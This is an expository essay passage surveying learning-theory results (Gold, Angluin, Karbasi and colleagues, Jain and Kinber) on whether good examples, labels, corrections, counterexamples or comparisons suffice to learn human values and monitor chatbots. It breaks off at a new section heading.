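# Learning human values from corrections versus good examples alone

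## What is being learned, and from which kinds of feedback

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements. It is useful when nobody can write the goal as a formula, which is why companies that build chatbots depend on it to make replies helpful, honest and harmless. People can teach such a system by showing it good behaviour or by reacting to what it does. Learning theorists have long asked whether those reactions supply something that no number of good examples could. The question goes back to E. Mark Gold's work in the 1960s on how a learner might acquire a language from its sentences.

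Suppose a learner can choose from infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A teacher either allows all of them (H-all) or allows all but one action s (H-s). The learner does not know s in advance, so its list of candidates, the hypothesis class, contains H-all, H-1, H-2, H-3 and so on. If the truth is H-17 and the teacher shows only allowed actions, the learner might see 4, then 212, then 9. It will never see 17, but at this point it has not seen 18 either. H-all permits every action the teacher shows, so no number of examples can rule it out, even though it wrongly permits 17. If the teacher instead allowed everything, 17 would eventually appear and rule out H-17. An argument of the kind Gold introduced uses this asymmetry to prove that no method of guessing succeeds on every candidate in the list.

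For a chatbot, read "action" as "reply", and 17 as a harmful reply that happens to be absent from every collection of good ones.

### A set of acceptable outputs, or a reward

The target, which is what the learner should recover, can take two forms. Learning theorists usually treat it as the set of acceptable outputs. People who train agents usually treat it as a reward function, which gives every output a number, with higher numbers for better outputs. H-17 is a set, while a reward function for the same teacher might give 1 to every allowed action and 0 to action 17.

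Theorems about sets don't carry over directly to rewards, mainly because a reward function has no built-in threshold. It defines a set of acceptable outputs only once somebody fixes the score that an output has to reach. Judgments of the form "this one is better" can't fix that score, because adding 5 to every score leaves them all unchanged. In the example, suppose the teacher prefers action 4 to action 17. That fits H-17, but it fits H-all equally well if 17 is allowed and merely dull. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) solves this by adding an outside option. The person may turn down every output on offer, and an output counts as acceptable if it scores above the option of rejecting it. This requires collecting a further kind of judgment, since no better way of fitting plain comparisons would have produced the threshold.

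Going from sets to rewards fails for a simpler reason, which is that a set doesn't rank its members. A learner that knows for certain that 4 and 9 are both allowed still doesn't know which is better.

Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, formalize the mismatch between good/bad labels and comparisons. Their learner has to estimate an unknown parameter that governs both where samples fall and which samples are good, and they prove that either kind of feedback can be strictly more informative than the other, depending on the problem. In one example, numbers are drawn from an exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero and decays at an unknown rate, and a number is good when its density exceeds a known level. The smaller of two numbers always has the higher density, whatever the rate, so comparisons carry no information about the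 rate. Labels do, because the cut-off between good and bad depends on the rate. They narrow the rate to two possible values, and the spread of the samples determines which is correct. A proof that labels suffice for some problem is therefore no evidence that comparisons would, and applying a result about one to the other requires a separate argument.

### Five kinds of data

*Positive data* are examples of acceptable outputs, with nothing marked as wrong. Learning theorists call a stream of them a text, and usually assume that every acceptable output eventually appears in it. In chatbot training, the clearest example is a file of replies that people wrote as demonstrations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model pre-training as a stream of correct statements with no feedback on the learner's guesses. They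 acknowledge that real training data contains plenty of errors, but assume correct data so that their negative results do not depend on bad data.

*Labelled data* mark each example as acceptable or unacceptable. For example, 4 is allowed and 17 is not. A stream that eventually labels every possible output is called an informant. Labels can come from a thumbs-down button under a reply or from a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. The learner may also choose which items to ask about. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls the question "is this item in the target?" a membership query. A learner that asks about 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a forbidden action if there is one. If there is none, it will keep asking forever, because no finite number of yeses proves H-all.

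A *correction* is feedback that something the learner produced was wrong, sometimes with what would have been right. For example, the learner takes action 17, and the teacher objects and perhaps suggests 12. A label on 17 reaches the learner only if somebody thought to include 17 or the learner thought to ask about it, whereas a correction comes because the learner took that action. But a learner that wrongly believes H-17 will avoid 17, so nobody will have occasion to tell it that 17 was fine. For a chatbot, a correction might be an annotator's rewrite of a faulty reply. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that rewrites take a lot of effort and depend on the annotator's skill. They also note that developers can use a rewrite to train the scoring network to prefer it to the original. The annotator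 may have meant that the original was unacceptable, but the comparison records only that it was worse.

A *counterexample* responds to a learner's whole hypothesis rather than to a single output. In Angluin's equivalence query, the learner proposes a candidate set, and the teacher either confirms it or returns an item on which the candidate and the target disagree. The learner can't choose which item it gets. If the learner proposes H-all when the truth is H-17, the teacher can only return 17. If it proposes H-17 when the truth is H-all, the teacher again returns 17, this time as an action the learner wrongly excluded. Counterexamples can therefore expose too much caution as well as too much permissiveness. Chatbot training has no real equivalent, because no annotator can check everything a model might write. The closest is a tester who looks for prompts that make the current model misbehave,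 but finding none doesn't confirm that the model is correct. Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and proposed checking the hypothesis against randomly drawn labelled examples instead.

The last kind of feedback is a *comparison*, a judgment that one of two outputs is better, such as 4 rather than 17. With chatbots, a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, shows several of the interfaces. Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the annotator had to favor one reply. Most developers reduce whatever scale they use to a chosen reply and a rejected one, so even when both replies are dangerous, one is still marked as chosen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about the training objective, which rewards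 the network for scoring one reply above another. The network's raw score does not measure absolute quality.

Researchers collect comparisons partly because, as Lambert stresses, people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Ranking can also produce more data points than rating. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that rating N replies gives N data points, while ranking them gives N(N−1)/2 pairs. For nine replies, that means 36 data points instead of 9, though the 36 are hardly independent.

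### What would count as success

Whether any of these data are enough depends on what the learner has to achieve, and a good deal of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from people assuming different goals for the learner.

The most demanding standard is to name the target, and it has stricter and looser versions. Angluin's exact identification requires the learner to stop and give the right answer, with one guess. Gold's identification in the limit allows any finite number of wrong guesses, provided the learner eventually settles on the target, and the learner need not be able to detect when it has done so. Probably approximately correct identification requires only that, with high probability, the final guess disagrees with the target on a small share of randomly drawn items. This version is the most practical, but it needs the most care where values are concerned. If action 17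 makes up one draw in a million, H-all is approximately correct to a very high standard even though it permits action 17, the only action the teacher forbade.

Often the user needs less than the target's name. It may be enough to narrow the field to candidates that agree on what to do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set this out with two functions. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, $f(R^*)$ the data it gives rise to, and $g(R^*)$ whatever the user wants to compute from it, such as the best action. Unlimited data still leave in play every reward $R$ with $f(R) = f(R^*)$. That ambiguity is harmless if

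$$f(R) = f(R^*) \implies g(R) = g(R^*).$$

Whether two sets of rewards agree on what to do depends on the task. Even a learner that has seen every comparison between actions cannot tell the true rewards from the same rewards with 5 added to each. This doesn't matter if the learner only has to find the best action, which is the same in both cases. But if it can also refuse when no action is good enough, the extra 5 points can turn a refusal into an action. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the rewards that remain possible given the data the "feasible set", and lists uses, such as transferring behaviour to a new environment, where picking the wrong member of the set may cause failure.

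The weakest aim is to behave acceptably without knowing the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that a learner can do this for any countable list of candidate sets, provided each set is infinite. The learner sees only positive data, gets no feedback on its own outputs, and after some finite time produces only new, acceptable outputs. With the numbered actions, the learner can do this with a very crude rule, always choosing the number one above the largest the teacher has shown. If 17 is the forbidden action, the rule can go wrong only until the teacher shows a number above 17, and the learner never finds out that any action is forbidden.

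The rule gives up range to do this, since it never goes back for the small numbers that the teacher has not yet shown, nearly all of which are allowed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method can likewise end up drawing on a narrow part of the acceptable set. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) reviews later work that grades intermediate goals by how much of the target the learner has to cover. Such learners can also be hard to supervise. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a monitor with only positive data can determine whether a system's outputs stay inside the target for exactly those lists of candidates whose members a learner can identify in the limit. In the numbered-actions example, a learner can therefore behave acceptably even though no monitor trained on the same good examples can reliably confirm this.

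### How developers train a chatbot

In practice, developers use positive data first and comparisons afterwards. They start with a network that has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and fine-tune it to imitate demonstrations that people wrote. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper and colleagues divide into three steps. First, the chatbot writes replies, typically in pairs, and people choose between them. Second, developers train a reward model, a network that scores replies, so that its scores predict those choices. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preferring one reply. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well, generally with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior. Many teams repeat these steps several times because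 the adjusted chatbot writes replies unlike the ones people judged, and the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar replies.

Pairwise comparisons do not fit neatly into the categories of learning theory. Like corrections, they concern the model's own outputs, at least while the judged replies are recent, but they do not mark anything as wrong. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels on single replies and written critiques do mark errors, but Lambert reports that developers use both much less than pairwise comparisons. So theorems about marked errors do not apply directly to the data that most reward models learn from.

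Researchers have defended four positions on what such data can achieve. The first is that good examples alone cannot determine the target, but marked errors can. The second is that good examples are often enough, because there are fewer candidates, or the aim is more modest, than the impossibility proofs assume. The third, held by researchers who work with rewards, is that comparisons determine the reward, up to differences that do not affect the choice of action, if people choose roughly as the Bradley-Terry model describes and the judged outputs cover what the trained model will produce. The fourth, which opposes the other three, is that no feedback of any kind reveals what people value without a further assumption about how their values lead to their judgments.

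## The case that good examples alone cannot fix the target and marked errors can

This position rests on two results from Gold's 1967 paper, whose abstract the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reproduces. A learner given examples marked as correct or incorrect (an "informant") can identify any context-sensitive language, which is a very broad category, but no learner given only correct examples (a "text") can identify even the whole class of regular languages. Regular languages are far simpler, and a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize them.

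### Gold's two results

The negative result is more general than the abstract suggests. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) states that no learner can identify a class from positive data if the class contains every finite set and at least one infinite set, as the class of regular languages does.

Suppose the teacher has shown 4, 212 and 9. The learner could guess that these three numbers are the whole target. If it always guesses exactly what it has seen, it gets every finite target right, because it eventually sees every member. If the target is infinite, though, it revises its guess forever. To succeed on an infinite set, a learner has to guess the whole set after some finite number of examples. But the teacher may have had a finite target in mind all along, and can keep repeating the same few examples. These all belong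 to the infinite set too, so they never give the learner a reason to return to a smaller guess. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, calls this failure over-generalization.

According to Gold's abstract, the class of context-sensitive languages can be learned from labelled data but not from good examples alone. The same reasoning covers any countable class, meaning any class whose members fit in a numbered list, as long as the learner can check whether a given item belongs to a given candidate. The learner keeps the list in a fixed order and always guesses the first candidate that agrees with every label so far.

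Suppose the target first appears at position $z$. Each of the $z-1$ candidates before it disagrees with the target on at least one item, either by permitting something wrong or by excluding something acceptable. The informant eventually labels every item, so each of these candidates contradicts some label after finitely many steps, and the learner rules it out permanently. Since there are only finitely many of them, the learner has ruled them all out by some finite step. From then on it guesses candidate $z$, which no correct label can contradict.

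In the numbered-actions example, with the hypotheses listed in the order H-all, H-1, H-2 and so on, this learner guesses H-all until a label forbids an action. If that action is 17, it switches to H-17. It changes its guess at most once. If H-all is true, its first guess is right, although it can never confirm this.

The same learner fails on positive data because such data can't eliminate a candidate that permits too much. If H-all is first in the list, the learner always guesses it, whatever the truth is. Moving H-all further down doesn't solve the problem, because only finitely many candidates can come before it. If H-all is in position 1,000, the learner still gets stuck on it for every target that comes later.

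### Why no finite set of good examples rules out an exception

Gold's negative theorem doesn't quite reach the numbered actions, since none of the candidates there is finite. Angluin found the exact boundary in 1980. Her condition uses a *tell-tale set*, which is a finite set $T$ of members of a candidate $L$ such that no strictly smaller candidate contains all of $T$. Writing $\subset$ for "strictly smaller than", this means that for every candidate $L'$ in the class

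$$T \subseteq L' \implies L' \not\subset L.$$

Once the learner has seen all of $T$, it can guess $L$ without the risk that the true set is a smaller candidate inside $L$. Angluin proved that a learner can identify a class from positive data exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale set. If the learner has to be a computer program, a single program must also be able to list each candidate's tell-tale set, a condition Shafer includes in his statement of the theorem.

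H-all has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of actions, however large, also fits a strictly smaller hypothesis. If the actions are 4, 9 and 212, for example, we can choose a larger number, such as 213, and H-213 permits all three.

Only H-all causes the problem, because it is the only candidate that contains a smaller one. H-17, for example, contains no other H-s, since each of those permits 17, so even the empty set is a tell-tale set for H-17. Shafer shows that positive data are enough once H-all is removed from the list. The learner guesses that the forbidden action is the smallest number the teacher has not yet shown. If the exception is 17, the teacher eventually shows 1 to 16, and the learner guesses 17 from then on. If H-all is put back on the list and is true, the smallest missing number keeps rising, so the learner guesses H-5, later H-23, and never settles.

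A cleverer learner would do no better, because a teacher can defeat any learner. The teacher withholds 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. A learner that succeeds on H-1 has to guess H-1 at some point. When it does, the teacher shows 1 and starts withholding the smallest number still unseen, say 58, while showing 59, 60 and upwards until the learner guesses H-58. Then the teacher shows 58, withholds the next unseen number, and continues in the same way. Every number eventually appears, so the sequence is a valid text for H-all, yet the learner changes its guess infinitely often. Real examples don't arrive in an order designed to mislead, and the opposing case covers what a learner can gain when they arrive at random.

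Both halves of Angluin's theorem have fairly short proofs. If tell-tale sets exist, the learner guesses the first candidate on its list that fits all the examples and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. An earlier candidate that lacks some member of the target stops fitting the examples when that member appears. The learner never guesses an earlier candidate that is strictly larger than the target, because by definition no candidate strictly contained in it includes its whole tell-tale set, so examples from the target can't include the whole set either.

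For the other half, suppose a learner succeeds on $L$. Then after some finite run of examples from $L$, no further examples from $L$ change its guess. Otherwise a teacher could keep making the learner change its guess while still showing all of $L$, much as in the trick with 1 and 58. The examples in that run form a tell-tale set. If a smaller candidate contained them all, a teacher with that smaller target could start with the same run, and the learner would keep guessing $L$ forever.

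For a chatbot, H-all corresponds to a rule like "answer every request", and H-17 to "answer every request except this one", where the possible exceptions are unlimited. If the developer could instead list the possible exceptions in advance as forty topics, one acceptable reply on each topic would give a tell-tale set for the permissive rule, and good examples would suffice. How much the impossibility matters for human values therefore depends on how open-ended the exceptions are, which the theorem doesn't determine because it takes the list of candidate rules as given.

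### Monitoring a system is as hard as identifying the target

Karbasi and colleagues apply these results to language models by changing the task. Their learner is a monitor that has to determine whether all of a system's outputs, a set $G$, lie inside the target $K$, the set of correct statements. It doesn't have to identify $K$. They call an output in $G$ but outside $K$ a hallucination.

An adversary picks $K$ from a countable list of candidates and shows the monitor one correct statement at each step, so that every correct statement eventually appears. The monitor can check whether the system would produce a given statement and whether a given candidate contains it. At each step, the monitor outputs 1 if it judges that $G$ stays inside $K$ and 0 if it judges that the system hallucinates. It succeeds if it is wrong only finitely many times.

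By Theorem 2.1, the equivalence mentioned earlier, the monitor's task is possible from positive data for exactly the same lists as identification, even though it looks easier because the monitor only has to answer yes or no.

The easy direction is to build a monitor from a learner that identifies the target. The monitor runs the learner on the examples and takes its current guess. At step $t$, it checks the first $t$ statements in a fixed ordering of all possible statements, and reports a hallucination if the system produces any of these statements that the guess excludes. Once the learner has settled on $K$, the monitor never raises a false alarm, and it finds any real hallucination when $t$ reaches that statement's position in the ordering.

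The reverse direction is more surprising because it turns a monitor that answers yes or no into a learner that names the target. Given a working monitor, the learner looks at the first $t$ candidates on its list and drops any that exclude an example. It then runs the monitor on each remaining candidate, treating the candidate as a system's output, and guesses the first one that passes. The examples rule out candidates that exclude something correct. They can't rule out candidates that are too large, but the monitor eventually rejects any candidate strictly larger than $K$ because it counts as a hallucinating system. The target passes both tests, so the guess settles on it.

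Suppose a system in the numbered example is willing to take any action. If a monitor could learn from acceptable actions alone whether this system ever misbehaves, it could also distinguish H-all from H-17, but Angluin's theorem rules that out.

The result depends on the system having infinitely many outputs. If a system can produce only ten known statements, the monitor can report a hallucination until all ten have appeared among the correct examples, and this works for every list. A chatbot with a limit on the length of its replies also has a finite set of outputs, so the same method would work in principle, but the wait would be impractically long. The set $G$ is an idealization in another way. A language model gives some probability to almost any string, so somebody would have to decide how probable a reply must be to count as one of its outputs.

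A learner can easily identify the target in Example 1 of Karbasi and colleagues' paper from positive data, though the paper presents it as a case that no learner can identify. The possible targets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. If the target is the multiples of 6 and the teacher shows 24 and 36, the learner guesses 12. When 18 arrives, it guesses 6, and it never goes lower because every example is a multiple of 6. In general, the guess reaches the right number $i$ by the time $i$ itself appears.

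The example does show that one method fails. A learner that discards candidates only when an example contradicts them can never discard the multiples of 1, which include every number. But this is a weakness of the method, not the data. Lange and colleagues give a theorem of Angluin's that positive data suffice whenever each item belongs to only finitely many candidates. The number 24 has eight divisors, so it belongs to eight candidates. On the list of numbered actions, by contrast, action 4 belongs to every candidate except H-4. Theorem 2.1 doesn't rely on the faulty example, and the numbered actions can replace that example.

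### What marked errors add

With labelled data, the monitor no longer needs the tell-tale condition. Theorem 2.3 of Karbasi and colleagues shows that it can succeed for every countable list, provided that every possible statement eventually arrives with a correct label. The monitor checks whether the system would produce any statement so far labelled incorrect. If so, the monitor reports a hallucination, and otherwise it approves the system. When the system is sound, no such statement exists, so the monitor is right from the start. When the system is unsound, at least one of its outputs is incorrect, and the label for that output arrives after finitely many steps.

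This proof uses neither the list of candidates nor the positive labels. The monitor needs no information about what correct statements have in common, because it only waits for somebody to point out an error that the system makes. That makes the theorem easy to believe, but it also means that the method relies almost entirely on the person supplying the labels to identify errors.

The monitor also never flags a sound system, but it passes an unsound one until the relevant label appears, so a pass doesn't prove that the system is sound. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks learning problems by the quality of their feedback, and places formal language learning at a level where evidence eventually refutes wrong hypotheses but never confirms the right one. That describes labelled data well but overstates what positive data can do, since they never refute a hypothesis that permits too much.

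None of these theorems limits how long the learner may have to wait. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, address this by assuming that examples arrive as independent random draws, and asking how fast the chance of a wrong answer falls. A learner has an exponential rate if, for every permitted way of drawing the examples, there are positive constants $C$ and $c$ such that

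$$\Pr[\text{wrong after } n \text{ examples}] \le C e^{-cn}.$$

They prove exponential rates for identification from positive and negative examples together. The learner that guesses the first consistent candidate gives a good idea of why. Suppose every item has some chance of turning up. For each of the $z-1$ candidates ahead of the target, pick an item on which it differs from the target, and let $p$ be the probability of the rarest of these items. The learner can be wrong after $n$ labelled examples only if at least one of the items has not yet appeared, and the chance of that is at most

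$$(z-1)(1-p)^n \le (z-1)e^{-pn}.$$

The exponential rate can still be slow, because its constants depend on the target and on how the examples arrive. If the truth is H-17 and action 17 makes up one draw in a million, the learner has about a 37 percent chance of being wrong after a million labels. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 4.6 million labels, and a thousand times as many if the error is a thousand times rarer.

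Kalavasis and colleagues also obtain such a rate from positive examples alone when the list of candidates is finite. With negative examples as well, the bound above holds for any countable list, including those without tell-tale sets.

In the same paper, Kalavasis and colleagues find a similar gap for systems that generate outputs instead of naming the target. They require a system to eventually produce every acceptable output it hasn't seen, and nothing unacceptable. They prove that for most lists, a large class of models, including those that predict text one token at a time, can't meet this standard from positive examples alone. With negative examples, the standard is achievable for every countable list. So marked errors can let a learner avoid the loss of range that came from always choosing a number above the largest one shown.

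Karbasi and colleagues write that their findings give theoretical support to feedback-based methods of training chatbots, such as RLHF. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that feedback after pre-training can be crucial because it encodes negative examples. The more cautious wording seems right. Theorem 2.3 is about a monitor that judges a fixed system, whereas RLHF changes the system, and the proof does not address whether those changes remove the errors that people marked. The theorem also requires labels that mark statements as incorrect, and it does not establish whether a comparison between two replies can replace such a label. The results do support the narrower claim that marked errors can settle questions that no number of correct examples could.

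### A correct label for every possible statement

The main objection to Theorem 2.3 is to its premise that the labels are correct and eventually cover every possible statement. Annotators label only a finite number of items.

A single unlabeled action can undo the guarantee. If annotators label every action except 17, the labels will never distinguish H-all from H-17, because the two candidates agree about every other action. The learner is then no better off than it was with positive data. For a chatbot, the gaps are also unlikely to be random. People label the kinds of reply they think to ask about, so a harmful reply that nobody imagined is especially likely to go unlabeled.

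A wrong label can be worse than a missing one. If an annotator mistakenly approves action 17 when the truth is H-17, the learner from Gold's setting discards the true candidate and never reconsiders it. If an annotator mistakenly marks action 4 as an error, a monitor of a system that takes action 4 raises a permanent false alarm. A more practical learner would weigh conflicting labels, but these proofs wouldn't cover it. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection still works with noisy negative examples, how many negative examples detection requires, and what other forms of feedback could achieve.

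The negative theorems idealize the data as heavily as the positive ones do, since a text contains every acceptable output and no mistakes. But this idealization makes the impossibility result stronger, because a learner that can fail after seeing every good example has no guarantee of success with a small, messy sample of them. A proof that a learner succeeds when it has every label doesn't show that it will succeed with a few million. The case that good examples can leave an exception undetected is therefore much stronger than the case that the labels developers can collect will reveal it.

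The monitor in the proof of Theorem 2.3 uses only the labels that mark errors in statements the system would itself produce. An annotator could therefore supply every label the monitor needs by reviewing only the system's own outputs, although a system with unlimited outputs would still require unlimited review.

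## Which corrections are enough

Correctly marked errors can be useless to a learner. *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007), a survey of learning from good examples plus some bad ones, includes a result by Shinohara that shows this. Suppose every candidate target excludes at least $n$ items. The teacher shows every acceptable item and also marks at least $n$ forbidden ones, which the learner does not choose. Shinohara proved that a learner can identify a class of targets from such data exactly when it could do so from the acceptable items alone.

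The reason is that the learner can make up the negatives itself. It lists the $n$ smallest numbers that the teacher has not yet shown and treats them as forbidden. Some of them may be allowed, but the teacher will eventually show those and they will drop off the list. After finitely many steps, the list contains the $n$ smallest forbidden numbers and stops changing. A method that works with any $n$ negatives will therefore work with this list, provided the learner restarts the method each time the list changes.

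The theorem doesn't cover the numbered actions, because H-all allows every action. A single negative example is enough to identify the right candidate in that case, since only H-17 forbids 17. The theorem does apply if we change the example slightly so that every candidate forbids all the odd numbers, and the learner is unsure only whether the teacher allows all the even numbers or all but one. The teacher can then mark every odd number up to 999,999 as forbidden, and the learner still can't tell whether 18 is allowed. A developer who collected half a million marks on gibberish replies would be in much the same position.

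Well-chosen negatives are far more useful. Jain and Kinber report a theorem by Baliga, Case and Jain that two of them are enough to identify any set that a computer program can enumerate. The teacher can use the negatives as a code, with forbidden item 40 meaning "the target is number 40 on the list", so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Baliga, Case and Jain therefore also considered learners that must succeed even when any other true negatives are mixed in with the chosen ones, which makes the code hard to read. With a finite number of chosen negatives, these learners can learn exactly what can be learned from full labels. For H-17, the only negative needed is 17. Most of the infinitely many labels in Gold's positive result are therefore unnecessary, but somebody has to know which few matter.

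Negatives drawn at random can also be more useful than arbitrary ones. Jain and Kinber construct a class in which one random negative identifies the target with probability 1, while no fixed number of arbitrary negatives helps. But they designed the class so that nearly every forbidden item encodes the target, which makes the result weak evidence about any realistic case.

### A counterexample to every over-permissive guess

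In Jain and Kinber's own model, the learner's guesses determine which errors matter, so the teacher doesn't have to foresee them. The learner sees the usual stream of acceptable items and proposes a hypothesis after each one. If the hypothesis permits anything forbidden, the teacher returns one such item, and otherwise returns nothing. The hypothesis may still exclude something acceptable, but that item will eventually appear in the stream.

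Positive examples and counterexamples together are enough to learn any class of hypotheses that a program can list, provided the program can also check whether a given item belongs to a given hypothesis. The learner always guesses the first hypothesis on the list that contains all the positive examples and none of the counterexamples seen so far.

The proof that the learner converges begins like the one for labelled data. If the target first appears at position $z$, the learner never moves past $z$ and never returns to a candidate it has dropped, so its guess settles at some position $j \le z$. If $j$ were smaller than $z$, the candidate there would contain every positive example, and so the whole target. Since it isn't the target, it would also permit something forbidden. The teacher would then return such an item, and the learner would drop the candidate rather than settle on it. So $j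 = z$.

If H-all is first on the list and H-17 is true, the learner proposes H-all, receives action 17 as a counterexample, and switches to H-17. With a stream of labels, it could have to wait millions of draws for action 17 to appear. In general, the learner needs at most $z-1$ counterexamples.

Counterexamples can also reduce the number of times a learner changes its mind. Jain and Kinber show that if a learner can identify a class with at most $n-1$ changes of mind using counterexamples, it may need as many as $2^n-2$ using full labels. For $n=5$, that is 4 changes with counterexamples and 30 with full labels. The numbered actions without H-all are another example. A learner can identify the forbidden action from good examples alone, but no fixed number of changes is enough for every possible exception. With counterexamples, one change is enough if the learner may guess H-all first.

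*Language Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* (Jain and Kinber, 2008) proves that the learner can identify just as many classes if each counterexample arrives after an arbitrary finite delay, or if the teacher only objects that the hypothesis permits something forbidden, without naming it. In the numbered example, this objection alone eliminates H-all. The learner then moves to H-1, drops it when action 1 appears, and continues until it reaches H-17, which no example contradicts.

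A limit on how far the teacher can look is more damaging. Suppose the target is instead either all the numbers or the numbers from 1 up to some maximum. The true maximum is 5, and the teacher checks no further than the largest example shown so far. Because the examples never go above 5, the teacher never finds that 6 is forbidden and never corrects the guess "all the numbers". Jain and Kinber prove that this limit does no harm when every candidate is infinite, as in the numbered actions, where the examples soon pass 17. A reviewer who checks a chatbot only on the kinds of reply already in its demonstrations is closer to the teacher who never checks 6.

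Jain and Kinber prove that some classes can be learned from full labels but not from corrections. By the theorem above, no program can both list the candidates in such a class and check any given item against each of them. This gap matters more to computability theorists than to chatbot developers, who can run any reward model they are considering on any reply.

### Judging a rule and judging an output

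The teacher in this proof judges a whole hypothesis, which no annotator does. When the learner asks "is it H-all?", either answer identifies the target, because a no comes with the counterexample 17. If the teacher instead judges one action at a time, the learner can never establish H-all, however many approvals it collects. Both teachers know the same target, but the first has in effect already searched through every action to answer the question about H-all, and the second leaves that search to the learner.

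Tîrnăucă and Kobayashi (2007), in *A Characterization of the Language Classes Learnable with Correction Queries*, set out how these kinds of question compare, starting from a ranking by Lange and Zilles. In simplified form, with each kind of learning handling strictly more classes than the one to its left, the ranking is

$$\text{membership queries} \subset \text{positive data} \subset \text{labelled data} = \text{equivalence queries}.$$

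Surprisingly, positive data do better than membership queries, even though a membership query can return a "no" and positive data never contain one.

Correction queries change this only slightly. In Tîrnăucă and Kobayashi's version, the learner submits a string and the teacher replies with the shortest ending that would make it acceptable, or reports that no ending would. Suppose the acceptable strings are "aa" and "aaaaa", and the learner knows only that the target is a finite set of strings of a's. It submits the empty string and gets back "aa". It then submits "aaa" and gets back the ending "aa", which gives "aaaaa". When it submits "aaaaaa", the teacher reports that no ending works, so the learner now knows the whole target. With yes-or-no answers, it could never be sure that some much longer string wasn't also acceptable. Correction queries are therefore stronger than membership queries,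 but Tîrnăucă and Kobayashi prove that, for classes where a program can compute the corrections, they are still weaker than learning in the limit from positive data.

The learner that asks questions has to stop and give one correct answer, while the learner that watches examples only has to succeed in the limit. Because these requirements differ, we can't conclude that good examples teach more than corrections do.

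One of Tîrnăucă and Kobayashi's classes illustrates the difference. The teacher picks some prime numbers and allows all their multiples. If the primes are 2 and 3, a learner that watches examples can guess the primes it has seen so far, and it will be right once both have appeared. A learner that asks questions can't safely stop, because if its questions and the answers have involved only numbers up to 1,000, the teacher might also allow the multiples of 1,009. The learner that watches examples can't rule this out either, but it can revise its guess if 1,009 turns up.

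If the learner never has to stop, the ranking reverses. A learner with unlimited queries can ask about every item in turn, which gives it an informant, and by Gold's theorem it can identify any class whose candidates a program can list and check. Yes-or-no answers are enough for this, so it doesn't need corrections. Unlimited questioning is the relevant comparison for a chatbot that its developers keep retraining, although the learner would need an endless supply of answers.

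An annotator's rewrite of a faulty reply is more like the nearest acceptable string than the shortest ending. Tîrnăucă's *A Note on the Relationship between Different Types of Correction Queries* proves that nearest-string corrections make no more classes learnable than yes-or-no answers do, because the learner can find the nearest acceptable string by asking about every string one edit away, then two edits away, and so on until the teacher says yes.

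A correction can save a learner many yes-or-no questions. If only one string is acceptable, a single correction supplies it, while a learner restricted to yes-or-no answers might have to try every string up to its length, which for a five-letter word means as many as 12.4 million questions. So a rewrite may be well worth the effort, even though patient questioning could in principle find the same information.

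### Replacing the all-seeing teacher with random checks

Angluin proposed random checks as a substitute for equivalence queries. The learner treats the first label that disagrees with its hypothesis as the teacher's counterexample. If every label agrees, it accepts the hypothesis.

How many checks are needed depends on two numbers, the error rate $\varepsilon$ that the user is willing to accept and the probability $\delta$ of accepting something worse. A hypothesis with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ survives one check with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and so survives $q$ independent checks with probability at most

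$$(1-\varepsilon)^q \le e^{-\varepsilon q}.$$

The learner may propose many hypotheses, and each one is a fresh opportunity to accept a bad one by luck. The total risk stays below $\delta$ if the first hypothesis gets a share $\delta/2$ of it, the second $\delta/4$, and the $i$-th $\delta/2^i$. Making $e^{-\varepsilon q}$ no larger than $\delta/2^i$ requires

$$q_i \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right).$$

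With an error rate of 0.001 and a failure probability of 0.01, the first hypothesis needs about 5,300 checks, the second about 6,000 and the tenth about 11,500. A developer could afford that many labels.

The 5,300 checks give the developer a guarantee only about the distribution they were drawn from. If action 17 makes up one draw in a million, 5,300 checks have about a 0.5 percent chance of including it, so H-all will almost certainly pass. Setting $\varepsilon$ at one in a million would require 5.3 million checks. If action 17 later becomes common, because users start asking for it or because further training shifts what the model produces, H-all can be wrong far more often than the accepted rate, and the results of the old checks won't reflect the change.

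Random counterexamples do have one advantage over an all-seeing teacher, who may choose the least helpful item available. Suppose exactly one of a million items is acceptable, and the learner guesses item 5 when the answer is item 80. The only possible counterexamples are items 5 and 80. An unhelpful teacher returns 5, which eliminates one candidate and leaves 999,999. A teacher who picks between the two at random returns 80 half the time, which identifies the answer. Angluin and Dohrn (2017) prove in *The Power of Random Counterexamples* that this advantage generalizes. With $n$ candidates, an unhelpful teacher can force a number of guesses proportional to $n$, whereas random counterexamples from a known distribution reduce the expected number to at most $\log_2 n$, or about 20 for a million candidates. Their teacher always finds a counterexample if one exists, whereas 5,300 random checks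 can miss one.

### Pairs that differ, and entries that are wrong

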